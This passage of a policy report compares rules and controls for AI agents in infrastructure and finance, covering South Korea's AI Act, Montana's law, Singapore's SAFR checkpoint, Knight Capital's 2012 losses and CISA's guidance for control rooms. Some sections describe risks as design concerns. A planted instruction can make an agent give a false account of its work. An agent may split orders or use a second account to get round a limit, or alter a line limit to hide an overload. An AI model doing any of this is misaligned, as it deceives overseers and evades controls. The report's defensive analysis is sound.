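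A $21,000 fine is trivial for a large utility. The corrective order may matter more, because the ministry can require the company to stop a practice immediately, and withdrawing a dispatch agent could cost far more than the fine.

However, the ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year for investigations, corrective orders and fines, so ordinary enforcement will not begin before late January 2027. Until then it will investigate only in exceptional cases. Shin & Kim give loss of life and human rights violations as examples, and Digital Today adds damage on a national scale. The ministry would presumably investigate if an agent's command caused a blackout that killed hospital patients, but not if a relay blocked the command, even though it could learn almost as much about the agent from the near miss.

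There appear to be no published corrective orders or fines under Article 34, and no survey of how many infrastructure companies have named a supervisor. This is unsurprising during a grace period and does not show whether companies comply.

Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, reported that when the Act's draft decree appeared, civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry said it would harm competitiveness. The government's later changes have mostly been about promoting AI. Amendments due to take effect on 21 July 2026 encourage public bodies to adopt it, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

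### American federal policy since 2024

In November 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security published its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, a set of voluntary recommendations for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies. It advised operators to account for AI in their cybersecurity, protect customers' data, be open about their use of AI and monitor how it performed. The framework divided responsibilities between organisations but left each operator to decide which of its staff could approve an agent's action.

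The framework came from an advisory board set up by President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the framework is now mainly of historical interest. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre, led by the same department, to share information about AI security threats with infrastructure companies. CISA's guidance on operational technology and the Five Eyes guide to agents are now more relevant to day-to-day operation.

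NIST provides the common vocabulary for much of this advice. Its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework groups the work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The Korean ministry drew on the framework for its own guideline and linked seven of the framework's provisions to human supervision. One is that organisations should define, assess and document their oversight processes. Another is that they should have a way to replace, disengage or deactivate a system whose results depart from its intended use.

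NIST is working on a profile that adapts the general framework to critical infrastructure. The profile could add useful detail, such as which commands an operator should be able to block or how often staff should practise working without the AI. But a profile is voluntary, like NIST's work on agent identity. Under the general framework, organisations should assign authority, but it doesn't specify who should have it.

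On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The accord does not assign decision authority inside an infrastructure operator either, because its signatories develop AI models or make the chips that run them, and none is a power utility, bank or railway. An auditor at a model developer might find that an agent tends to exceed its instructions, which a grid company would want to know. But the auditor would not decide who in the grid company's control room may open a breaker.

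Operators do not have to report whether they follow any of these voluntary documents, so there is no reliable count of how many do.

### Montana's missing shutdown requirement

Montana's Right to Compute Act became law on 16 April 2025. It mainly protects people's right to own and use computing equipment from government restrictions, but one section covers critical infrastructure controlled by AI. The Montana Legislature changed that section considerably between the bill as introduced, *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), and the text that passed, the *Right to Compute Act* (2025).

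| | Bill as introduced | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any AI system that wholly or partly controls a facility | Only a "critical" AI system that does so |
| Shutdown | Operator must be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time | No requirement |
| Working without the AI | Fallback mechanism and a plan to keep the facility running | No explicit requirement |
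| Testing | Annual review and tests of the risk policy | No requirement |
| Risk policy | Required, with the contents above | A "reasonable" policy that considers NIST's framework or another recognised one |

Senator Daniel Zolnikov, the bill's sponsor, requested the change from shutdown capabilities to a risk management policy, according to an amendment sheet from the Montana Legislature. The original bill required operators to be able to shut down an AI system and to consider the disruption that a full shutdown might cause, but it did not require a shutdown at any particular moment. It therefore already allowed for the reasonable argument in favor of the change, that a plant engineer knows better than a legislator when it is safe to switch off an AI system.

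The final duty is light. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires the operator to develop its policy "after deploying the system" but sets no deadline, so an agent could run a waterworks for months before anyone wrote down its risks. A plan the operator has prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply. The section also refers to the standard "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a slip for ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI systems.

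The definitions narrow the duty further. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) lists 22 categories of critical facility in Montana law, including power plants, water systems and telecom networks. But a system is "critical" only if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the Act does not define. The Act also excludes networking and cybersecurity technologies, so an agent that reconfigures a telecom network may be exempt even though the network is a critical facility.

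It also excludes technology that communicates in natural language to inform users or make recommendations, if an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content. A control-room assistant built on a language model would probably be exempt, while an agent that sends commands probably would not, though a supplier could try to describe it as an assistant.

The contents list in Montana Code Annotated's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) has no section on penalties or enforcement, and no decisions applying the infrastructure section appear to have been published. The Act may even make a later shutdown rule harder to adopt. Government restrictions that infringe the right to compute must be narrowly tailored to a "compelling government interest". The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI and return a facility to human control as an example of such an interest, but the final text replaces that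 example with the development of a risk policy. The list of examples is open-ended, so a state agency could still defend a shutdown rule, but without the example that would have supported it most clearly.

As of MultiState's spring 2025 survey, no other state had copied the infrastructure section. Arizona had just passed a law, mainly of interest to cryptocurrency miners, that stops local governments from restricting the use of computing power at home. New Hampshire was considering a constitutional amendment to create a right to compute, but the proposal had made less progress than Montana's.

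### Common minimums or sector expertise

The best argument for the Korean approach is that every provider of high-impact AI faces the same basic duties. A supplier cannot undercut its competitors by leaving out supervision, and a small water company gets some protection without negotiating for it. The ministry can demand documents, inspect premises and order changes, while an American agency that has published voluntary advice cannot require operators to follow it. The ministry's powers are valuable even when fines are small, provided it uses them once the grace period ends.

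Supporters of guidance can argue that it is faster to update than law. South Korea introduced its first comprehensive AI bill in 2021, passed the Act in December 2024 and will not begin ordinary enforcement until 2027 at the earliest. By then, the agents in control rooms may differ greatly from the systems legislators had in mind. American agencies can revise a guide in months, and engineers who understand railways or substations can write the detailed provisions. A uniform law may also impose the same paperwork on a harmless forecasting tool as on an agent that controls a reactor's cooling.

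A country can have both a law and guidelines that change quickly, which weakens the argument about speed. The Korean ministry revised its classification guidelines within a week while the Act stayed the same. The need for sector expertise is a stronger argument against putting numerical limits or lists of commands into a general law.

It is not a good argument against every legal minimum. Montana's original bill required operators to be able to take back control and to test each year whether they could keep running without the AI. An inspector could check both without understanding the model, and each sector could decide what counts as a "reasonable" time for taking back control. That might be an hour for a water tank but could be less than a second for a power line.

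## Finance: Singapore's checks on agents and the older limits on automated trading

A bank can measure many of an agent's actions in money and have a computer check each one against a limit. A control room has no such common unit, since one breaker may feed an empty warehouse and the next a hospital. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, used this advantage of finance in a white paper of 3 July 2026, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). Eight companies helped write it, including HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa.

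"Runtime" here means the moment when an agent tries to act. Banks already test models before they deploy them and audit the results afterwards. According to Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, the white paper's criticism is that nothing in this routine checks an action just before it takes effect. SAFR adds a checkpoint at that point. According to Fintech News Singapore, it is meant for actions such as starting payments, submitting trading orders, approving credit and settling insurance claims.

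### The four components of SAFR

An agent that wants to act first submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the four components that deal with the envelope:

- Agent identity: the system matches the action to a registered agent before it evaluates anything else.
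- Controls repository: this is the bank's rulebook, and it supplies the rules that apply to the action.
- Disposition engine: this compares the action with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes.
- Audit log: this keeps a tamper-evident record of every decision, to which the system can only add.

The rules in the repository come from the user's mandate, which states what the agent may do, and from the bank's own policies, product rules and regulation. If a company lets its agent pay any supplier up to S$50,000 but the bank accepts no more than S$20,000 from an agent, the bank should apply the lower limit. Millstone's design for office agents follows the same principle.

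The disposition engine can deny the action, execute it automatically, escalate it to a person, or "observe" it, letting it proceed but flagging it for monitoring. Observing suits an unusual but recoverable action, such as a transfer between two accounts of the same company. It gives little protection when the money goes to a stranger, who may have moved it elsewhere before anyone reads the flag.

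Boksic reports five factors for setting these outcomes: how reversible the action is, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how far it departs from normal behaviour. China's item 6 lists none of them. Two banks could still weigh the factors differently, but a supervisor could at least ask both to explain their choices under the same five headings.

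SAFR also covers what happens after escalation. The white paper describes current practice as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline or audit record. A bank that adopts the framework should therefore decide how long an approver has to respond and what happens if nobody does. Refusing a payment is usually the safest default, since the agent can submit it again.

The audit log must record the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and its basis, and the time each stage took. This is much more specific than the log requirements in Chinese and EU law. The timings could help reveal careless approval, such as a manager approving 60 payments in two minutes and spending about two seconds on each.

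### One payment agent and its limits

Suppose a shipping company in Singapore has an agent pay its suppliers. The company's mandate allows the agent to pay up to S$10,000 at a time without approval. Larger payments need the treasurer's approval, and all payments in a day, including those the treasurer approves, may total at most S$40,000. These numbers are invented, because SAFR leaves such limits to the institution.

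If *x* is the next payment and *T* is the total already paid or set aside that day, the bank executes the payment automatically only when both conditions hold:

*x* ≤ 10,000 and *T* + *x* ≤ 40,000

The agent then has the following day:

| Proposed payment | Amount | Day's total if it goes through | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel supplier | S$6,000 | S$6,000 | Bank executes it automatically |
| Repair yard | S$18,000 | S$24,000 | Bank holds it until the treasurer approves |
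| Packaging supplier, four payments | S$3,900 each | S$39,600 | Bank executes each one automatically |
| Packaging supplier, fifth payment | S$3,900 | S$43,500 | Bank denies it |

The fifth packaging payment is well below S$10,000, so a bank that checked only the size of each payment would let it through, along with any similar payments that followed. Criminals have long split transfers to stay below a reporting threshold, and an agent could produce the same pattern by accident, for instance by retrying a payment because it never received the confirmation.

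A daily total works only if the bank keeps it up to date. Suppose the total stands at S$35,700 when two requests for S$3,900 arrive together. If the bank checks both against S$35,700, each appears to bring the total to S$39,600, so both pass and the actual total reaches S$43,500. To prevent this, the bank has to set the first amount aside before it checks the second. It also needs to repeat the check after an approval, because the total may have risen while the request was waiting for the treasurer.

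The total should be counted per company account, not per agent. Otherwise, a company with three payment agents has a combined limit of S$120,000, and an attacker who can register a fourth agent raises it further. A rolling 24-hour total would also prevent an agent from paying S$40,000 at 23:58 and the same again at 00:01, which it could do if the limit reset at midnight.

The forged invoice described earlier would pass all of these checks because it is for S$9,000 and appears to come from an approved supplier. In this example, the limits cap the company's daily losses at S$40,000 but do not prevent losses.

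### Weak points in the checkpoint

According to Fintech News Singapore, a bank can install SAFR either by building an agent to produce the governance record before every action or by adding a gateway that intercepts an existing agent's calls to other systems. If the agent has no other route to the payment system, the gateway is the stronger control because it doesn't rely on the agent to report its own actions. A built-in record can include more detail about the reasons for an action. A bank could reasonably use both and compare them.

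The comparison would be useful because the envelope comes from the agent. Boksic points to the white paper's own warning that an attacker who plants instructions in the agent's data could make it submit a false but consistent account of its work. The agent might report that it had checked an invoice against a purchase order when it had never opened the order. A separate record of the agent's calls would reveal this. Boksic's employer, Treblle, sells software that makes such records, so he has an interest in saying that banks need them, but his argument applies to any supplier's software.

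Some of SAFR's controls are also less certain than a payment limit. Boksic distinguishes generic controls, such as authorisation and exposure limits, from controls specific to AI. The generic controls give the same answer every time, while the AI-specific ones assess things like the quality of the agent's evidence and often produce only a probability. A bank should not let a high score on an AI-specific control override a failure on a generic one. For example, a payment that would take the day's total above S$40,000 still fails the limit, however convincing the invoice looks.

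MAS reports that companies have already applied the framework to payments, wealth management and work with clients, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). The examples come from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC with Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. They are stronger evidence that the design can fit real products than that it stops harmful actions, partly because Mastercard and Visa helped write the white paper and so did not test the framework independently.

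### SAFR's legal status in Singapore

SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it is not meant to predict what MAS will require later.

Some lawyers nevertheless advise treating SAFR as a preview. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* describes how MAS develops voluntary AI principles with the industry and later uses them in its conversations with the firms it supervises, starting with principles on fairness and accountability in 2018. Charltons Quantum expects inspectors to ask about SAFR in time. That prediction is in some tension with the paper's own disclaimer, but preparing takes little extra work, since a bank that runs payment agents needs limits and logs anyway.

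MAS's draft Guidelines on AI Risk Management carry more immediate weight than SAFR. MAS consulted on them from November 2025 to 31 January 2026. They set out its supervisory expectations for financial institutions and cover AI agents (Ang and Samynathan, 2026, in *Fintech 2026*). The guidelines address how an institution governs AI as a whole, while SAFR addresses the moment before an individual payment.

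Singapore's general framework for agents comes from a different authority, the Info-communications Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is also voluntary and applies to organisations in every sector. It asks them to limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, install technical controls, and give users enough information to use agents responsibly.

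The two frameworks complement each other, although neither depends on the other. Using IMDA's, the shipping company would ask whether an agent should pay suppliers at all, who is responsible for its mistakes and how to train the treasurer. SAFR would then turn the answers into rules that the bank's computer can apply. MAS built SAFR on an earlier toolkit from its Project MindForge, so a bank that follows one framework may not satisfy the other.

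SAFR's next phase concerns customers' own agents, which a bank can't inspect or configure. Some people already give such agents their banking passwords. The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* reported that MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised against this on 19 November. When a customer shares a password with an agent, the bank can't tell the two apart or know what the customer told the agent to do.

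The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) plans a "Know Your Agent" protocol. An agent would show the bank whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, and where it comes from, and the bank would decide what to let it do. MAS will also set up a sandbox for agents that handle corporate treasuries and payments. For treasury agents, the company sets the mandate and the bank sets the controls, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*.

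Chia also asked, without answering, who is responsible if an agent exceeds its instructions. IT Brief New Zealand reports that this is unclear under payment rules across much of the Asia-Pacific region. In the example above, if the bank had let the fifth packaging payment through, it would find it hard to blame the company, because the mandate contained the limit. Responsibility for the forged invoice is harder to assign, because the agent stayed within its mandate and the bank followed its rules. The loss could fall on the company, the bank or the agent's supplier.

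### The older limits on automated trading

Stock markets faced a similar problem before language models existed, when brokers' computers began sending orders faster than people could read them. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check every order before it leaves the firm. The checks must block any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, has a price or size that looks wrong, or seems to duplicate another order. The thresholds apply to the combined total of orders as well as to each one. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the checks, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

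The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, set similar limits on price, value, volume and number of messages. They also require a kill function that lets an investment firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue. Staff must monitor trading in real time, and the system must raise an alert within five seconds of the triggering event. The EU's AI Act and the Chinese policy set no comparable time limit for alerts.

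These rules are binding and apply whatever the type of software, so a broker must still check orders sent by a language model. In that respect, a trading agent in New York or Frankfurt already faces firmer limits than SAFR sets for a payment agent in Singapore. But the limits cover only the size, price and number of orders, and an agent can lose a lot of money on orders that are each reasonable on their own.

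### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented case of missing limits is that of Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares. On 1 August 2012 the firm lost more than $460 million because of an error in conventional software that used no AI. The SEC described the events in its 2013 order against the firm.

Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician failed to copy the code to the eighth server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders meant for the new function activated Power Peg on the eighth server.

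Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it once a customer's order was complete. Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software in 2005 and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders long after it had filled the originals. While processing 212 customer orders, it sent millions of orders to the market, which resulted in about 4 million trades in 154 stocks within roughly 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

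A check on the total would have caught this early. The account where these positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders. The positions reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. A working block at $2 million, or even at $100 million, would have kept the loss to a small fraction of its actual size. The block would not have repaired the faulty server, and some customers' orders would have gone unfilled.

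Knight also lacked a simpler check that compared the orders leaving its servers with the orders that had come in. Once the firm had bought the 1,000 shares a customer wanted, any further purchase for that order was plainly an error. A payment system can apply the same check by refusing to pay more in total than the invoice amount. If an agent tried to pay one S$3,900 bill five times, the system would block the second payment, long before the limit on the daily total applied.

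Knight received warnings before the market opened, when its systems sent staff 97 emails that referred to Power Peg and an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The emails had no clear recipient or expected action.

The staff's first attempt at a repair then made the problem worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, so diagnosing the fault while trading continued was expensive. A kill function lets a firm stop trading before it looks for the cause. It has to block new orders as well as cancel waiting ones, because most of Knight's orders became trades almost at once and could no longer be cancelled.

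The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the Market Access Rule, which was in force throughout the incident but did not prevent it. Knight had a written limit, much as a bank might write one into an agent's instructions, but the software that sent the orders never checked it.

Knight's Power Peg made the same mistake every time, so a total or a comparison was certain to expose it. An AI agent that reaches a limit, by contrast, may look for another way to finish its task, such as splitting an order or using a second account. The limit has to cover those routes too, which is another reason to apply it to the firm's money rather than to one agent.

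### Britain's named managers

British regulators have chosen not to write rules for AI in finance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and markets, has said it will rely on its existing framework because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. The most important parts of that framework are the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which requires a firm to name the person responsible for each important area. If an AI payment agent breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the responsible manager if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

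The regime gives a senior person a strong motive to ask difficult questions before an agent goes live. South Korea also requires a company to publish a supervisor's name, but the British manager has more to lose, including a career. But "reasonable steps" is hard to interpret for a new technology, so a manager can't easily tell whether a daily total, a kill function and a monthly review are enough, and may only find out after a customer has lost money.

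The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this approach in its January 2026 report on AI in financial services. It accused the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury of waiting to see what happened, and said this exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and on what senior managers must be able to show. It also asked for stress tests simulating an AI-driven market shock. Finally, it asked the government to designate important AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties", which would let regulators supervise the services these companies provide to banks.

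The Bank of England said at the time that it had already taken steps to assess the risks and strengthen the system, and that it would respond to the recommendations in full later. The FCA said it would review the report. Neither body addressed the committee's best point, that the law on critical third parties had been in force for a year and the government had not yet designated any companies under it. The problem of rules going out of date does not apply here, because the power already exists.

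The regulators' defence is stronger on agents. Sasha Mills of the Bank of England has since cited a survey in which 80% of firms used AI agents but only 2% had given them broad autonomy, and none used them for core financial actions, according to Head Topics' *MAS Launches AI Missions to Close Regulatory Gap in Financial Tech*. If those figures are right, regulators still have some time to see which controls work. Mills wanted narrow, revocable permissions, human approval of key decisions, auditable logs and the ability to pause a system instantly. These controls are close to SAFR's, and Britain has not made them a rule for agents either.

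The figures also depend on what counts as an agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) puts real-time card-fraud systems in the highest of its five tiers of autonomy, because they approve or decline a payment within milliseconds without a person approving the decision first. Many banks have used software like this for years. A firm that counts it will report much more autonomy than one that counts only systems built on language models.

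Hsu, a former acting head of the American agency that supervises national banks, and his co-authors propose that a firm state, for each agent, how autonomous it is, where it may work, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. This statement could help a British manager show reasonable steps. Each part comes with a test that it can fail. A claim that people approve the agent's payments fails if the approval log shows that they accept everything by reflex. A claim about a control fails if the control exists only on paper, a test that Knight's $2 million limit would have failed.

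The statement would also lapse when the firm makes an important change, such as a new model or wider access. The proposal is a working draft, and its lead authors belong to MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks and would have a role in such a scheme. But it addresses a gap that also exists outside Britain. Hsu and colleagues note that in April 2026 the American banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their revised guidance on managing the risks of models.

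### Many agents selling at once

All the controls described so far apply within a single firm. Suppose 100 investment firms each let an agent sell up to $50 million of bonds in an hour, a sensible limit for each firm. If bad news leads all the agents to sell the full amount in the same hour, $5 billion of bonds reaches the market. No firm has breached its limit, and each firm's log records correct behaviour. But the price falls, which may give the agents a reason to sell more.

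Something similar happened on 6 May 2010, again without modern AI, according to a joint report by the SEC and the American futures regulator. A large fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, a limit that probably seemed cautious to the fund. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster and added to the fall in prices.

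The futures exchange's safeguard paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied and then began to recover. The exchange could see everyone's orders and stop them all at once, whereas a kill function at one firm would have removed only that firm's orders.

AI agents could make such episodes more common if they draw the same conclusions from the same news, but the evidence is mixed. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee had language models take part in an experiment on herd behaviour, in which traders can follow either their own information or the crowd. The models followed the crowd less than people had in earlier versions of the experiment. When explicitly told to maximise profit, however, they could be led to herd when herding was profitable. A simple laboratory market is a poor guide to the size of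 a real sell-off, but the result suggests that the instructions firms give their agents may matter as much as the model.

Speed is a separate concern. Chia said in October that customers' agents might move money for differences in return too small for people to bother with (Tan, 2026, *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*). A bank counts on most depositors leaving their savings in place for months. If their agents compare interest rates every hour, a small bank could lose a large share of its deposits in an afternoon, even if its customers had authorised every transfer and all of them passed SAFR's checks. The bank could slow withdrawals by agents, but this might alarm customers and cause the run it was trying to avoid.

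### One supplier behind many banks

Banks may also depend on the same few companies for their models. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, the three most common suppliers made up 44% of the model providers that firms named, and 73% of the cloud providers. The same year, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the world's main economies, listed reliance on a few suppliers and similar behaviour across markets among its main concerns about AI. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms used AI. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence how many banks the failure of one model would affect.

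An outage is the easier failure to plan for. If the model behind the shipping company's agent goes offline, the treasurer can make the day's payments by hand. If the same model serves 30 banks and thousands of companies, an outage will stop many agents at once, and suppliers who expected money that afternoon will be unable to pay others. Stopping is the right fail-safe state for one payment agent, but it can cause a cash shortage if they all stop. The exit plans that DORA requires are less useful when every other bank is also trying to switch model providers.

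A shared fault that leaves the agents running is harder to notice. A new version of a popular model might misread a common form of invoice, and the banks using that model would all make the same mistake in the same week. Each bank would see too few odd payments to suspect a pattern. Hsu and colleagues describe a smaller version of the problem within a single company. Staff at the American bank BNY build agents on a shared platform. If such a platform contains a compromised tool or gives out too much access, every agent has the fault at once, but assessments of the individual agents don't show it.

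Hsu and colleagues suggest assessing the platform separately, limiting what any agent built on it can do, and treating every agent's assessment as void if that limit fails. Regulators could apply the same reasoning to a model that many banks share. They would need to know which banks use it and for what, be able to test it directly, and require its supplier to tell all the banks quickly when one of them finds a fault. Britain's power over critical third parties could provide much of this once the government designates a supplier. SAFR's audit logs could also help if banks recorded the model's version with each decision and could safely compare logs with their competitors.

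## Energy: AI in control rooms and industrial systems

Banks can limit an agent by sums of money, but a power company needs limits that also account for heat, timing and the state of the grid. The main international advice on this subject is the guidance on AI in operational technology published on 3 December 2025. CISA and ASD's ACSC led the work, joined by the NSA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The oil company BP and several companies that sell security products to industry also contributed.

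The guidance is voluntary and has four principles:

- Understand AI, including its particular risks and the training that staff will need.
- Consider whether and how to use AI in the plant, given its data, its suppliers and its older equipment.
- Establish governance and assurance, which means assigning responsibility and testing the system away from live equipment first.
- Embed oversight and fail-safe practices, so that people notice failures and the plant can keep running.

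Under the second principle, the agencies ask operators to check whether an established tool already meets their needs. Their example is a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and requires that false alarms be rare. The agencies name only one risk in this example, that staff might replace equipment too early. Missing a failing generator seems more dangerous, so a real operator should also set a maximum rate of missed failures.

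### Language models and safety decisions

The firmest advice, from CISA, is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". The agencies explain that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information. They also note that language models usually have some built-in randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Engineers who test a safety system need it to respond the same way every time.

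"Safety" here means physical safety, such as preventing injury or damage to equipment, so the sentence doesn't rule out using a language model to draft a maintenance schedule or summarise a shift. The boundary is less clear in a power grid, where moving generation from one station to another is usually a question of cost but becomes a safety decision when a line is overheating.

The agencies say that predictive models typically run close to the equipment, while language models run in business networks, often on data copied from the plant. They advise operators to limit how much AI of any kind actively controls equipment without a person in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it.

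### Sending data out without letting commands in

An AI system can get the plant measurements it needs without a permanent connection into the control network. CISA recommends that the control network send this data out to the AI system, preferably through one-way transfers. The strictest version is a data diode, a device with a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so no data can travel back.

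A data diode physically enforces read-only access, but an attacker who takes over the AI system can still corrupt its advice or steal its data. The agencies identify network diagrams and safety documents as valuable to attackers for years, whereas a single voltage reading soon loses most of its value. Operators should therefore export only the data the AI needs.

This arrangement suits an adviser better than an agent, because an agent behind a data diode can't carry out its own proposals. An operator who wants the agent to act has to build a separate route for commands. A sensible route would accept only a short list of commands, check each value against fixed limits and require a valid approval, without giving it general access to the control network.

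Some new industrial devices come with AI built in, and a few may need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise buyers to ask whether the devices can run on site, and to negotiate a contract that lets the operator switch the AI features off. Otherwise, a company could block one agent's access and a supplier's update could still open another route.

### Human responsibility and fail-safe states

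CISA's guidance states that "humans are responsible for functional safety", the engineering term for the physical safety that control systems provide. CISA asks companies to define the roles of their managers, engineers and suppliers, but lets them decide who answers for a particular command. A power company could make the shift operator responsible for switching and a protection engineer responsible for relay settings. It would then have to give both of them the authority to overrule the AI.

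The agencies also warn that people who rely on AI may lose the ability to run equipment manually. They recommend training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine. A separate sensor is a useful check only if the AI doesn't use its readings, since a faulty sensor would otherwise mislead the AI and then appear to confirm its output.

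When the AI fails or performs poorly, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies advise operators to set thresholds for this in advance, but do not suggest numbers. They also advise operators to include the steps for bypassing the AI in their emergency procedures. For example, a grid company might stop using an AI demand forecast once its average error over an hour exceeded 5%, but it would first need to know that its older forecast did better in the same conditions.

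### An overloaded power line

Suppose a power line with a normal rating of 400 megawatts (MW) is carrying 460 MW, or 115% of its rating. It can do this for 15 minutes before the wires may overheat and sag too close to the ground. An agent proposes reducing output by 150 MW at a power station on the sending side of the line and increasing it by 150 MW on the receiving side. The numbers are invented, but dispatchers use this kind of calculation.

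Electricity spreads over every available path, so shifting 150 MW of generation does not take 150 MW off this line. Engineers use a shift factor, the share of the change that appears on a particular line. With a factor of 0.5, the new flow is:

460 − (0.5 × 150) = 385 MW, or about 96% of the rating

If a neighbouring line has just returned to service and the agent's model does not yet include it, the true factor might be 0.3. The flow would then fall only to 415 MW, leaving the line overloaded. A conventional simulator with current measurements should therefore check the proposal before anyone approves it, including whether the shift would overload another line.

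The two power stations can each change their output by 15 MW a minute. To take the necessary 60 MW off the line, they have to shift 120 MW, which takes eight minutes. They must start by minute 7 to finish by minute 15, so the dispatcher has to answer by minute 5 to leave a two-minute margin.

| Time | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 0 | The control system alerts the dispatcher; the agent reads the measurements, runs simulations and prepares a proposal | Agent, alone |
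| Minute 1 | The dispatcher receives the proposal with the measured and predicted flows, and can approve, change or reject it | Dispatcher |
| Minute 3 | If nobody has answered, the control system calls a second dispatcher | Fixed rule |
| Minute 5 | If there is still no answer, the proposal expires and a conventional program starts a smaller shift | Engineers, who approved the program in advance |
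| Minute 13 | The flow reaches 400 MW if the shift began at minute 5 and the factor is 0.5 | – |
| Minute 15 | The equipment reaches its limit | – |

When nobody answers a request for approval, a bank can refuse the payment, but refusing to shift power off an overheating line would let it keep overheating. Silence shouldn't count as approval either, because nobody has checked the agent's plan. The power company therefore needs a third option, chosen and tested before the emergency.

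The agent's plan may fit the present state of the grid better than the conventional program, which engineers may have written months ago, so the program should also pass a simulation before it starts. A company could eventually let the agent choose among several shifts that engineers have already approved. It should be slower to let the agent design and execute its own, since dispatchers are most likely to miss a request during a storm, when the agent's model is also most likely to be out of date.

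Some actions should stay with a person throughout, including manually cutting off customers, changing the settings of protection equipment and raising the line's 15-minute limit. If the agent could change the limit, it could clear the overload from the screen without reducing the flow on the line. If the flow is still too high at minute 10, a dispatcher may have to disconnect some customers, so someone with the authority to do that must always be in the control room.

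### Protection that works without the agent

Grids already have devices that act without waiting for a dispatcher. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line and, when it detects a short circuit, signals a breaker to open. This often takes about a tenth of a second, whereas a language model may need several seconds to produce an answer.

The relay should be independent for safety as well as speed. If it needed the agent's permission to act, a software crash, a lost connection or a planted instruction could disable the grid's main controls and its protection at the same time. The relay therefore needs its own measurements, power supply and logic, and the agent should be unable to change its settings. Sharma and Pursiainen point to an ISO/IEC technical report that discusses the same arrangement, in which safety functions that don't use AI protect equipment that AI controls.

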